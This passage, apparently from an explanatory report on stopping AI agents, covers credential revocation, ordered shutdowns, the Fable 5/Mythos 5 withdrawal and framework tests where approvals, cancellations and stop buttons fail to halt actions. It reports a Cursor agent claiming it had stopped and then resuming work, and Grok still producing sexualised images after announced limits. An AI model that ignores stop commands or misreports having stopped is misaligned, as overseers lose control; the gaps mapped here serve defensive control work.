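| What someone cuts | Queued payments and the retry | Transfer file at the bank | Who can do it |
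|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | Go out | Goes out at noon | The company's IT staff |
| Access to the model | Go out | Goes out at noon | The company or the model's provider |
| The payment program's bank credential | Fail | Goes out at noon | The colleague who manages the bank login |
| The payment program's connection to the bank | Wait, and may go out later | Goes out at noon | The company's network staff |
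| The company's bank account | Fail | Fails, if the freeze comes before noon | The bank |

Freezing the account is the only single step that stops everything, but it would also stop wages and rent. The accountant can do less damage by having the credential cancelled before 10:15 and then asking the bank to recall the one file. If nobody can reach the colleague in time, blocking the connection to the bank would hold the payments until someone can remove them from the queue.

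The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC advises organisations to ensure they can always "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that stopping the process may not be enough, and that organisations may also need to restrict network access quickly and cut communication between the agent and its model.

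If the accountant's company applied those three cuts only to the agent, the payment program would keep sending the thirty payments, because it is separate software with its own connection. The NCSC's advice on credentials is more relevant. It counts every credential an agent can use as part of the "blast radius", the area that a failure could damage, and recommends giving each agent its own identity with only the permissions its task requires. A company can then cancel one agent's access without locking out the others, as cancelling a shared login would.

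### Why a cancelled login can go on working

The table assumes that the bank looks up the credential before each payment, but many online services do not. When a program logs in, the login server gives it a token, a signed digital pass that states what the program may do and when the pass expires. The service that carries out the request checks the signature and the expiry time without contacting the login server. Cancelling the login prevents the program from getting another token, but the one it already holds still works until it expires.

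Revoking the token itself may not be enough to stop the system. Zhu and Wang note that revocation under OAuth, a widely used standard for granting programs access, invalidates a named token at the server that issued it. Other credentials obtained with that token may remain valid. A service may also have stored an earlier decision to allow access, or accepted work that it will finish without checking the token again.

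Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest a way to budget for actions that may still get through after a revocation:

actions after revocation = v × (TTL + δ)

Here v is the number of actions per minute, TTL ("time to live") is how long a service may rely on a permission before checking it again, and δ is how long news of the revocation takes to arrive. Suppose the payment program makes four payments a minute, each of €4,200, its token lasts an hour, and the news takes a minute to arrive. Up to 244 payments, worth about €1 million, could follow the revocation. With a five-minute token there could be at most 24, worth about €100,000.

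The NCSC therefore recommends the shortest practical lifetime. A permission that expires unless renewed is called a lease. Leases help because an agent that loses contact with its controllers soon loses its powers too. But if the login server fails, every program that depends on five-minute tokens will stop within five minutes, including those that were working properly.

A service can also check a list of cancelled tokens before acting, but it then depends on the list being available and up to date. In a serious emergency, the login server's operators can replace the key that signs all tokens. Once services stop accepting the old key, all tokens signed with it fail, no matter who holds them.

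The NCSC also suggests using a proxy, an intermediate program that adds the credential to each request without revealing it to the agent. The company can then stop the agent's requests at the proxy immediately, even if the credential is valid for another hour. This works only if the agent has no other route to the service.

### Helpers with permissions of their own

Agents often hand parts of their work to other agents, which may receive their own credentials. Those credentials still work after the first agent's credential is cancelled. The company could cancel the credentials of every agent the work was passed to, but some of those agents may also be working for someone else.

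Suppose the invoice agent and a payroll agent both use a currency converter, which uses a helper that looks up exchange rates. If the company withdraws the invoice agent's permission to use the converter and cuts off everything below that point, it also disrupts the payroll. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation. The opposite error, under-revocation, occurs when a helper belongs to another company. If the first company cancels only the permissions in its own records, the helper may keep working without valid permission.

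VERA, the system they propose, treats each permission as a link in a network. A helper stays authorized as long as at least one unbroken chain of permissions connects it to a source that everyone trusts. When someone withdraws a link e from the network G, the agents to cut off are

reach(G) − reach(G without e)

where "reach" means all agents that such a chain connects to a trusted source. In the example, the converter and the rate helper are in both sets because the payroll agent's permission still connects them, so neither is cut off. The companies sign each permission and each withdrawal, which lets another company check the result without asking a central server.

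To test the rule, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of task and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. They then withdrew permissions one at a time from the recorded runs and compared VERA with simpler rules.

| Rule | Withdrawals in which it cut off exactly the right agents |
|---|---|
| Cut off everything below the withdrawn permission | 35.7% of 1,960 |
| Cut off only what one company's records show | 49.0% of 1,960 |
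| VERA | 100% of 1,960 |

VERA's own rule determined which answers counted as right, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The simpler rules' failures are more informative. Cutting off everything below wrongly stopped the shared helper in all 320 withdrawals where it had another valid permission. The rule based on one company's records missed at least one agent in all 880 withdrawals that should have cut off a helper elsewhere. These were controlled tasks, so the results don't show how often the errors happen in real companies. But Liu and colleagues examined the code of 28 outside applications and found shared helpers in 31 of the 47 networks they extracted, so the problem is unlikely to be confined to their tests.

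In an emergency, staff may withdraw several permissions at once. If the invoice agent and the payroll agent both lose the right to use the converter, a program that checks each withdrawal separately will treat the other permission as still valid each time. It will therefore leave the converter connected, although no valid permission remains. In randomly generated networks, this method missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of the combinations tested. Removing all the withdrawn links before checking which agents are still connected avoids the error.

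VERA also assumes that one surviving permission is enough, which would be wrong for a helper that needs two approvals. It doesn't specify how news of a withdrawal reaches everyone who needs it, and δ stands for the delay in spreading that news. A company should sometimes ignore the surviving permission. If the converter may have received malicious instructions from the invoice agent, the company should cut it off even though the payroll agent is still permitted to use it. Liu and colleagues accept that broader revocation suits some purposes, such as dealing with a stolen key.

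### Work that the agent has already handed over

Deciding correctly which helpers keep their permissions doesn't cancel the jobs they have already accepted. The converter may still hold a job from the invoice agent, and it must not finish that job just because the payroll agent is allowed to give it other jobs. Zhu and Wang's method for this aims at what they call root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant of authority, such as the company's decision to let the invoice agent pay suppliers. Quiescence here means that nothing can take a new action under that grant, although work under other grants may continue.

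1. A central record retires the grant, and from then on nobody can issue or extend permissions under it.
2. Every service that could carry out a harmful action sets up a fence, a check that refuses any later action relying on the retired grant, even one scheduled beforehand.
3. The services account for actions they accepted before the fence went up and for messages still in transit.
4. A shared job may continue only if another valid grant is sufficient by itself, and only after a fresh check that switches the job to that grant.

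Their tests show why the second step matters. In each comparison, a worker program had scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. The service still accepted the action in both runs where the task was cancelled, and in the one run where the grant was retired without a fence. It refused the action in both runs where the grant was retired and a fence was added. The fence also worked after a restart, and against a program that had opened its records before the grant was retired.

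All 17 test cases ended as Zhu and Wang expected, and a separate checking program confirmed the results. But the tests ran locally with harmless records in place of real actions, and no bank or other outside service took part. A few runs are enough to show that a scheduled action can survive after its grant is retired, but not how often this happens or whether outside companies would provide the fences.

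The method also requires a great deal of preparation. The company needs a complete list of the services the agent's authority can reach, every service must enforce the fence, and each job must carry a reliable record of the grant it depends on. For the invoice agent, the bank would have to take part. Even then, if the bank had accepted the transfer file at 9:58 and made no further check before noon, a fence set up at ten would not stop the transfers.

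### Shutting down in the right order

Cutting the power to a whole chemical plant is dangerous partly because the cooling pumps may stop while the chemicals in a vessel keep reacting and giving off heat.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a vessel holds ten tonnes of liquid and the reaction produces 500 kilowatts of heat. If each kilogram needs 3 kilojoules to warm by one degree, then without cooling the temperature rises by

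500 / (10,000 × 3) ≈ 0.017 degrees a second

or one degree a minute. A vessel that can safely get 30 degrees hotter would seem to allow half an hour. But many reactions speed up as they warm, and if this one doubles its rate for every ten degrees, the first ten degrees take about seven minutes, the next ten less than four and the last ten less than two. The whole rise takes under 13 minutes.

Operators of such a plant would therefore shut off the supply of fresh chemicals first and keep the cooling and stirring on. They might also add a substance that slows the reaction, or release pressure through a pipe built for the purpose. They would switch off the pumps only when the contents were cool. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, cooling failed after a successful stop. The operating reactors shut down automatically when an earthquake struck in March 2011, but the fuel kept producing heat.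 The tsunami that followed knocked out most of the power for cooling, and three reactor cores melted.

Staff who run computer services also need to know which parts are causing harm and which are keeping other people safe. A hospital might use an AI system to decide which scans its doctors should read first. If the ranking goes wrong, staff should switch it off and show the scans in order of arrival. Shutting down the whole system would stop the mistakes but also keep doctors from seeing any scans.

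To stop the invoice agent, the company should first block payments to the bank, then stop the agent from approving more, and end the programs last. For routine maintenance, engineers commonly stop a service from accepting new work, let it finish what it has and then switch it off, but here that would send thirty payments that nobody has checked. If the company ended the payment program in the middle of a transfer, staff might not know whether the bank had received the money, and the program might send it again after a restart. The company should also keep the payment log available and have someone pay urgent invoices by hand.

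### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, an order calling for a narrow stop led Anthropic to make a broad one by withdrawing two models. Anthropic said it received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June (Ranasinghe, *Anthropic Halts Foreign Accesss To Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

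The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, and Inquirer's *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos* (2026) reports that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but the company could not sort its users by nationality. Business Today's *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access* (2026) quotes a company statement that the "net effect" of the order was that Anthropic had to disable both models abruptly for all customers.

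Anthropic announced this the same day, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. If both times are in the same time zone, the announcement came less than seven hours after the directive, although the last customers may have lost access somewhat later. The company could act quickly because it controlled access to both models and did not need to know anything about the people it cut off.

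A narrower stop would have required information that internet services rarely collect. A user's location doesn't reveal nationality, since a French engineer may work in Boston. A business customer may have hundreds of employees using one account, or may have built the model into a product for the public. Greenberg Traurig says companies now need to evaluate whether to have controls that check users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic might have kept the models available to Americans, but it would have had to check the documents of a great many people to prepare for an order that might never have come.

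American customers lost access although the directive did not cover them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries, where businesses were looking to such models to find and fix software weaknesses. A stop ordered for national security may therefore have slowed some defensive work. Anthropic's other models remained available, so customers could move at least some of their work to them.

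### Choosing between a narrow and a broad stop

A narrow stop does less damage to people who have nothing to do with the emergency, but it may miss part of the system. If H is the harm that a successful stop would prevent, s the chance that a stop succeeds and c its cost, the broad stop is better on average when

(s<sub>broad</sub> − s<sub>narrow</sub>) × H > c<sub>broad</sub> − c<sub>narrow</sub>

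Suppose cancelling one credential costs $5,000 in delayed work and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while shutting down the whole payment service costs $200,000 and succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The broad stop costs $195,000 more and is 19 percentage points more likely to succeed, so it is better only if the harm exceeds $195,000 / 0.19, or about $1.03 million. On 12 June the narrow stop had almost no chance of success because Anthropic had no way to carry it out. Whether the broad stop was justified depends on how much harm foreign access could have done, and the government did not publish enough for outsiders to judge.

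In November 2026, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned policymakers in *AI Kill Switches* that the broader the effect of a stop, the more collateral damage or disruption it may cause. They point out that people can act narrowly or broadly at every level of a system. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or everything. A company that wants narrow stops can therefore keep all six places to cut, but it has to prepare a precise way of cutting at each.

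How much to shut off also depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that a provider could deal with a criminal who is misusing a commercial model by blocking that person's address or access. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader stops, which different organisations would have to coordinate. Whoever orders a stop has to know where the incident is coming from, which stop would end it with the least disruption, who controls that stop and how to check that it worked.

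People seldom know all this in the first few minutes. If the time budget allows, they can try the narrow stop first and use the broad one if that fails. Suppose the narrow stop takes four minutes, checking it takes one and the broad stop takes three. Trying both takes eight minutes, so a holder with only six should start with the broad stop and restore harmless parts as staff identify them. Starting with the broad stop makes the most sense when service can be restored quickly, but Anthropic took 19 days to give all its customers the two models back.

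## When the interface says stopped and the back end still acts

A system may keep acting even after someone chooses the right place to interrupt it, uses the right control and sees the screen confirm the stop. The accountant's page showed "Paused" while thirty payments were waiting to go out. The page and the back end are separate programs, and the page correctly shows what has stopped only if a developer has made sure that it does.

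The interface and the back end can disagree in three ways. The interface may hide a function or grey it out while the server still accepts requests for it. For example, the company might remove the "Pay now button" from its web page, but the payment program might still pay if a valid request arrives by another route. A stop button may also change the display without stopping the work, as Pause does for the queued payments. Or the interface may disable the stop button while the agent is working, so the accountant can see the payments going out but can't use the button to stop them.

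### Functions hidden in one place and open in another

The client is the program on the user's side, and the server is the program that carries out its requests. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Its entry *CWE-602* describes a server that relies on the client to protect it. This is unsafe because the user can alter the client or remove its checks, and a server that makes no checks of its own will accept whatever it receives.

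In one of MITRE's examples, a server has one command for logging in and another for changing an address. The client sends the second only after the first has succeeded. The server relies on every client to follow this order, so it never checks whether the person changing the address has logged in.

MITRE advises repeating on the server every check that the client makes. It also advises managing trust in one place, because a developer who has to add the same check to many routes may forget one. Hiding the button is still useful because honest users can see that the function is off, and a request that the client should have prevented may be a sign of an attack that the server can detect. GCVE's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, a page in a vulnerability database, lists 285 vulnerabilities that refer to this weakness.

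Hiding a button can fail to stop an action even if nobody is attacking the system. Agents often send requests through a programming interface without loading the web page, so removing a button from the page doesn't affect them. PocketOS lost its database in a similar way, because Railway's delay covered only the website.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on the social network X, in its own app and on a separate website. In January 2026 it drew widespread condemnation for producing undressed images of women and children. On 9 January, Grok began telling X users that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate app still generated images without a subscription. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* noted that Grok was refusing to make images in its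 replies to posts, but called the paywall "pretty leaky".

On 14 January, X announced that it had prevented "the Grok account" from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. DW reported that the restriction applied to all users, including subscribers. But Diciu reported for the British broadcaster LBC that Guardian journalists could still use the standalone app to make sexualised clips from photographs of real women and post them on X. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a later test in which a reporter for The Verge used photographs of himself. Grok still removed his clothes in the app, on the website and on the chatbot page on X.

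X's statement may have been literally true, since the Grok account is only the account that answers posts on X. People who read the statement as a promise about all of Grok would have been wrong.

xAI had not fully withdrawn the function by the time Reuters retested it. Nine reporters obtained sexualised images from 45 of 55 prompts after X had announced its new limits, and from 29 of 43 prompts five days later, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). These figures don't reveal whether some routes had no check or whether a check was in place and misjudged the requests. xAI could fix a missing check by moving it to a point that every route passes through, but a check that misjudges requests would fail there too.

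Microsoft had a similar problem with Copilot, which offers companies ready-made AI agents. Administrators can set a policy that blocks all users from accessing these agents. In August 2025, Digital Watch's *Copilot policy flaw allows unauthorized access to AI agents* reported that Copilot was not enforcing this policy and that people could still install some of the agents. Administrators had to block agents one at a time. Microsoft had introduced 107 of them in May, according to NCC-CSIRT's *Microsoft Copilot Agent Policy Let Any Users Access AI Agents*, a notice from a Nigerian government security team. Blocking them all by hand would take nearly two hours at one minute each.

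Joshua Berkowitz's *Microsoft Copilot Agent Policy Flaw* explains that the programming interface did not enforce the policy and that Microsoft had fixed this by August 2025. That date is uncertain because it comes from a personal blog.

Microsoft later created a comparable gap on purpose. According to its *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025), from 15 December 2025 the Researcher and Analyst agents would stay available to everyone with a Copilot licence even if an administrator had disabled Copilot agents in the settings. Microsoft gave a month's notice and told administrators to review their access controls. But an administrator who hadn't read the notice could switch off "agents" in an emergency and reasonably believe that all of them were off.

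### A stop button that passes on a request

Slack, a workplace chat service, lets companies connect their own agents to its channels and shows a stop button while an agent is working. Slack's *agent_session_stopped event* documents what happens when someone clicks it. Slack stops any message the agent is in the middle of writing on the screen and sends the agent's software, which Slack calls the app, a notice that the user pressed stop. The app should then do three things:

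1. Stop any work in progress for that conversation.
2. Clean up, and confirm to the user that the work has stopped.
3. Change the status of the session, which until then still shows that the agent is processing.

Slack itself can't stop an agent's work, because the work runs on the app developer's computers. If the developer's code only changes the status, the user will see a stopped agent while the work continues. The half-written message also stops growing as soon as the user clicks stop, so the agent can appear to have stopped before the app receives the notice.

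Slack rightly leaves the status unchanged when the user clicks stop. If an app doesn't act on the notice, it still shows that it is processing, so the user has some reason to doubt that the stop worked.

Users of coding tools have described stops that failed. Cursor is a program for writing software in which an agent can edit files and run commands. In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user of a late December 2025 version typed requests to stop and then pressed the stop and cancel buttons. A member of Cursor's staff noted that the agent had written that it had stopped and was awaiting instructions, then immediately started a new task. The staff member called this a critical bug. The user saw no repeat after an update, but according to another post in the thread, it kept happening in a version from 1 January 2026.

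A second thread, *Cursor Agent is acting uncontrollably after prompts are stopped*, concerns a version from June 2026. The user complained that the agent changed files and saved changes to the project's permanent history after being stopped. Cursor's staff explained that Stop ends the agent's current turn, but a command already running may continue until it finishes. This would explain one late change, but not an agent that starts again by itself. According to the company's logs, the two requests the user identified had finished normally. The logs did not record what happened on the user's computer, so staff asked for a screen recording.

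These are complaints from individual users, so we can't infer from them how often Stop fails. The explanation from Cursor's staff is better evidence because it describes how the button works for everyone. To prevent late changes, users can require approval for each command, as the staff recommended.

### A stop button that no one can press

In March 2026, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, told the agent to continue an earlier conversation and saw it go off course. The user would normally have pressed Stop, but the button "wasn't enabled", according to the forum post *Antigravity 1.2.5.0 Agent stuck can't be stopped*, which doesn't establish why.

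A reasonable design can cause such a fault. Developers often enable a stop button only while the page registers work in progress, so that users don't press it needlessly. If the page misses the message that work has started, the button stays disabled. When an app has not signed up to receive stop notices, Slack shows a loading indicator that users can't click. This is less misleading than a button that does nothing, but users still can't stop the agent from there.

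The simplest remedy is to leave the button enabled all the time. Pressing it when the agent is idle does no harm, and the server can check whether there is anything to stop.

Administrators can face the same problem. When Microsoft released the Researcher and Analyst agents in June 2025, administrators had working options for changing who could use them, but Microsoft had disabled those options by January 2026, according to Topedia's *Explained for Copilot agents* (2026). An administrator who learned that one of the agents was leaking data would have to find another way to cut it off.

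### Testing what "stop" means in six frameworks

Many developers build agents with a framework, ready-made software that passes the model's requests to tools and tracks the work. Frameworks also provide controls for stopping: a pause for human approval, cancellation, and a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these controls prevent actions from taking effect.

Khan first set out what an operator would expect from them, in four clauses:

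1. Approval: while a person is deciding, no action that needs approval takes effect.
2. Rejection: an action that the person rejects never takes effect.
3. Resumption: each action takes effect at most once, even if the work pauses and resumes.
4. Cancellation and timeout: once the operator has seen that the work has stopped, none of its actions take effect.

An action takes effect at its commit point, when the program can no longer withdraw it by itself. For an e-mail, that is when the program hands it over for delivery. An agent may therefore draft an e-mail during a pause without breaking the first clause, but may not send it.

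None of the frameworks formally guarantees all this. Khan infers it from the controls' names and documentation, and leaves the developers to say whether each departure from it is a bug or deliberate. But someone who presses Reject has no reason to think the refund may already have gone out.

Each test was a very small program that always did the same thing and used no AI model, so any failure came from the framework and not from a model's unpredictable choices. An entry in a log stood in for an e-mail or payment. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure, then checked whether the entry appeared when it should not have.

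| Framework | Action takes effect while approval is pending | Earlier action repeats after resuming | Action takes effect after cancellation | Action takes effect after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
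| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | No, but it reports the timeout only after the action |

All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action let another action through while the request is pending. They can work on several branches of a task at once, and a request for approval pauses only its own branch. Rejecting the action on the other branch after it has taken effect achieves nothing, so the second clause fails along with the first.

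LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LangGraph.js, repeat actions because they resume a paused step from its beginning. If the step sends an e-mail and then asks for approval, it sends the e-mail again once the person approves. LangGraph's documentation describes this behavior. The three frameworks that passed keep a record of completed work.

Whether cancelling stops a tool depends on how the developer wrote it. A tool may run in a worker thread, which is a part of the program that runs alongside the rest. The framework can stop waiting for the thread but can't interrupt it, so the tool finishes its work after the operator has seen the cancellation. LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's all cancelled cleanly when the tool used a method that Python can interrupt. LangGraph.js failed even when the tool used the equivalent method in JavaScript.

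The frameworks differed most on timeouts. OpenAI's doesn't allow a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt, so the developer learns about the problem while building the agent. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit in the versions tested, so Khan set one externally by a standard method.

### A refund that leaves before its approval

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer complaints, and a supervisor has to approve refunds. The developer has put the request for approval on one branch and the refund on another, both in the same step. With invented times, the failure runs as follows:

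1. At 14:00:00.000, the agent decides to refund €80, and the framework starts both branches.
2. At 14:00:00.005, the first branch asks for approval and pauses.
3. At 14:00:00.020, the second branch sends the refund to the payment company. This is the commit point.
4. At 14:00:00.030, the step ends, and the supervisor's screen shows a refund waiting for approval.
5. At 14:00:40, the supervisor rejects it. The screen shows "Rejected", but the customer is getting the €80.

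A faster supervisor could not have prevented this, because the approval request appeared only after the refund had gone out. Khan demonstrated the same sequence in LangGraph with a real web request, which reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the rejection. That interval was how long the test waited before rejecting. In another test, Khan varied that wait from zero to two seconds, and the action went through in all 20 runs at each setting.

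Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request and one to three actions, to find out which actions take effect while the workflow is paused for approval. All 577 actions in the same step as the request did. None of the 331 actions scheduled for a later step on other branches did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval on its own branch.

In LangGraph, the pause therefore holds back every step after the one in which it begins. If the shop's developer had put the refund after the approval on the same branch, the supervisor's rejection would have prevented it. But a developer may not realise that the order matters, or may let the model decide which actions to run together.

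### How often agents run into the gap

Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran each one 100 times on each of three tasks. An action got through during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs (about 18 per cent). GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and the DeepSeek model for none.

Most agents in real use probably leak much less often than 18 per cent of the time. Khan wrote the tasks and chose these three because in earlier tests they had led models to request an important action together with a harmless lookup. The test program also put the approval and the action on separate branches, so the action went ahead without approval every time a model combined it with a lookup. The 18 per cent therefore measures how often models combined the two on tasks chosen to encourage it.

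On tasks written by other people, the models were far less likely to request an action that needed approval together with other actions. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude through τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for airlines and shops. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. In 71 cases they requested at least one action that would need approval, and they never combined it with a harmless lookup. Claude never requested two such actions together, but GPT-4o did in nine of its 52 cases. In those nine, approving one action would not have stopped the other from running.

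Whether models work one step at a time also depends on the task. When Khan asked GPT-4o to do two consequential things, such as publishing software and notifying people, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Khan chose these tasks because they needed two actions, but such tasks are not unusual. In τ-bench, the reference solutions for 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two changes. A company that relies on its model working one step at a time could lose that protection when it changes the model or gives it a different task.

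Khan also collected 13 public reports of stop controls failing in these frameworks. Some described work that was repeated or that continued after being cancelled, but none described an action taking effect while someone was deciding whether to approve it. Such cases may be rare, or people may not notice them.

Khan, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, designed both the tests and the repair the paper proposes. The results for the frameworks are still fairly strong evidence, because the test programs are small, give the same result each time and specify the exact versions. Developers may have changed the frameworks since, and the live runs are much weaker evidence about agents in ordinary use.

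### A check at the commit point

If two branches run at once and the request for approval pauses only one of them, the framework can handle the other in three ways. It can make that branch wait, which slows the work. It can let the action go ahead, which makes the approval meaningless. Or it can let the branch continue but hold the action just before the commit point.

Khan chose to hold the action and built SoundGate, a small program that runs outside the framework. Before a tool sends an e-mail or a payment, it has to ask SoundGate for permission. SoundGate applies these rules in order:

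1. If someone has cancelled this piece of work, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

In the shop example, the second branch would request permission at 14:00:00.020, and SoundGate would hold the refund. The agent could still look up other orders, because SoundGate holds only the refund. When the supervisor rejected the refund forty seconds later, it would not have been sent. If the framework then repeated the step, the third rule would apply to the second attempt.

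To apply the second rule, SoundGate has to recognise a repeated action. Each action therefore carries a label, such as "refund for order 512", which has to stay the same if the framework repeats the step. If the developer's code creates a new label each time, SoundGate will treat a repeated refund as a new one. If two different refunds share a label, it will refuse the second, but someone will at least notice that a customer hasn't been paid.

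With SoundGate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of 1,200 live runs. It also blocked the cancellation and timeout failures in the frameworks that had them. In 20 τ-bench conversations, it released all 20 legitimate changes, adding about 1.1 milliseconds to each, while a typical conversation lasted more than half a minute. In a separate speed test, a request for permission typically took 53 microseconds. If SoundGate first saves each decision to disk so that a crash doesn't erase it, the delay is usually around ten milliseconds. None of these delays matters much for refunds, which take a person seconds or minutes to approve.

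Even a program this small can contain serious errors. Khan's testing exposed a fault that could have released the same action twice, and a mathematical check of the design found another in how late rejections were recorded. Khan fixed both.

All of this depends on every action passing through the check, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect one tool to SoundGate, that tool will send its e-mails unchecked. Khan reduces this risk by having the operating system block every network connection except the one to SoundGate. The forgotten tool then fails with an error, and the developer finds out. A tool could still do harm by changing files on a shared disk, so file access needs its own restrictions.

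Grok's restrictions did not meet this condition if xAI checked requests on some routes but not others. A check when the model returns a finished image would cover the app, the website and X, but it would still have to recognise which images to block. The Copilot policy needed to apply where the server grants access to an agent, whichever page or program sent the request.

A check at the commit point can't stop an action it has already allowed. Some actions have more than one commit point. A hotel may reserve money on a guest's card and collect it later. If someone approves the reservation but rejects the collection, the money stays reserved until someone releases it. Developers have to decide which of these stages needs a person's approval.

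For the invoice agent, the company could have the payment program check the Pause setting immediately before each transfer as well as when it picks up a new invoice. That check would hold the queued payments and the retry, but it could not stop the file already at the bank.

The payment program would also need a rule for when it can't reach the control plane to read the setting. Under SoundGate's rule, a tool must not act if it can't get an answer. This prevents a failed check from letting unapproved payments through, but the company can't pay anyone through the agent while the check is down.

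## What load does to a stop

Load is the amount of work that reaches a machine or a person in a given time. It becomes a problem as it approaches capacity, the amount that the machine or person can handle in that time. A program that checks each payment before it goes through needs only a few milliseconds per check when it isn't busy. In an emergency, thousands of requests may already be waiting for that program, and the accountant who wants to stop the agent may have six colleagues asking her what has gone wrong.

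Load on a machine consists of traffic, queued work and retries of failed requests, while load on a person consists of requests and decisions that arrive together. Emergencies increase both, and a stop order has to get through the same machines and people. Suppose programs send a server 100 requests a second and attempt each one up to three times. If half the attempts fail, the server receives 100 + 50 + 25 = 175 requests a second, and if they all fail, it receives 300. The extra requests can cause further failures, so the load may go on rising after someone has repaired the original fault. Customers also phone again when nobody answers, and staff may face an alarm flood like the one at Milford Haven.

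### A stop command that waits its turn

Suppose a control plane handles commands one at a time, in the order they arrive, and a stop command joins the end of the queue. In the simplest model of a queue, the mean time from joining it to completion is

mean time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The table applies this to a control plane that can handle ten commands a minute. The last column shows what happens if a stop command is allowed to go to the front of the queue.

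| Commands arriving per minute | Mean time in the ordinary queue | Mean time for a stop command that goes first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 9 | 1 minute | 11 seconds |
| 9.9 | 10 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 12 | Keeps growing | 12 seconds |

When arrivals rise by a tenth, from 9 to 9.9 a minute, the mean time becomes ten times as long. An engineer who tests the stop command under light load will therefore learn very little about how long it takes under heavy load.

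The formula assumes that commands arrive randomly and independently, that most take less than the average six seconds to process while a few take much longer, and that nobody gives up waiting. It also assumes that these rates have been steady for a long time. At 9.9 arrivals a minute, if the queue started empty, the mean time per command would take days to settle at ten minutes, so a short surge just below capacity causes shorter delays than the table shows. But in an emergency one fault may produce hundreds of commands at once, and arrivals can exceed the capacity of ten a minute. At 12 a minute, the backlog grows by two commands every minute. After half an hour, 60 commands are waiting, and a new one takes about six minutes to get through.

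A time budget has to allow for the longest plausible time, and in this model one command in 20 takes more than three times the mean. In May 2025, an overloaded control plane at Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, delayed customers' commands to create and delete virtual machines. Google Cloud (2025) reported that at the peak the median delay rose from seconds to minutes, and the delay for the slowest commands rose from minutes to hours. A customer who wanted to delete a machine because a program on it was misbehaving could have waited hours.

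A stop command with priority waits only for the command already being handled, which in the example takes another six seconds on average, and then takes six seconds to handle. Reserving a server for stop commands would cut the total to about six seconds, but the company would have to pay for a server that is nearly always idle. Both arrangements work only while few commands use them. If engineers mark nine commands a minute as urgent, those commands queue behind one another and the average total time returns to about a minute. Priority at the control plane also doesn't help a command that is delayed before it gets there, by a congested network or a login page that has locked its sender out.

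### Three outages

At 11:45 a.m. Pacific time on 2 June 2019, a program that automates data-centre maintenance shut down the software controlling Google's network in several places at once, because of a bug and two wrong settings. The network ran normally for a few minutes without that software, then withdrew the routes between some locations, which congested the remaining routes. Google Cloud (2019) reports that an alert reached engineers within two minutes, but that their tools had to compete with other traffic on the congested network and failed, which made it much harder to find the cause.

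Google's network did prioritize small, urgent flows by dropping bulky traffic, according to a company statement quoted by Data Center Frontier. That evidently did not protect the engineers' tools well enough. The engineers fell back on plans that included lowering the priority of other traffic and travelling to secure facilities, which also took time. At 13:01 they halted the maintenance program. This prevented more shutdowns but did not restore the network, because the control software had lost its settings and staff had to rebuild them.

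On 11 December 2024, OpenAI caused an outage by installing a monitoring service on its clusters, groups of computers managed by a program called Kubernetes. Its engineers knew the cause almost at once. The service made every computer in a cluster send requests to the control plane, the part of Kubernetes that manages the cluster, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. If that work grew in proportion to the cluster's size, a cluster ten times as large put a hundred times the load on its control plane, so a trial on a smaller cluster could easily miss the problem.

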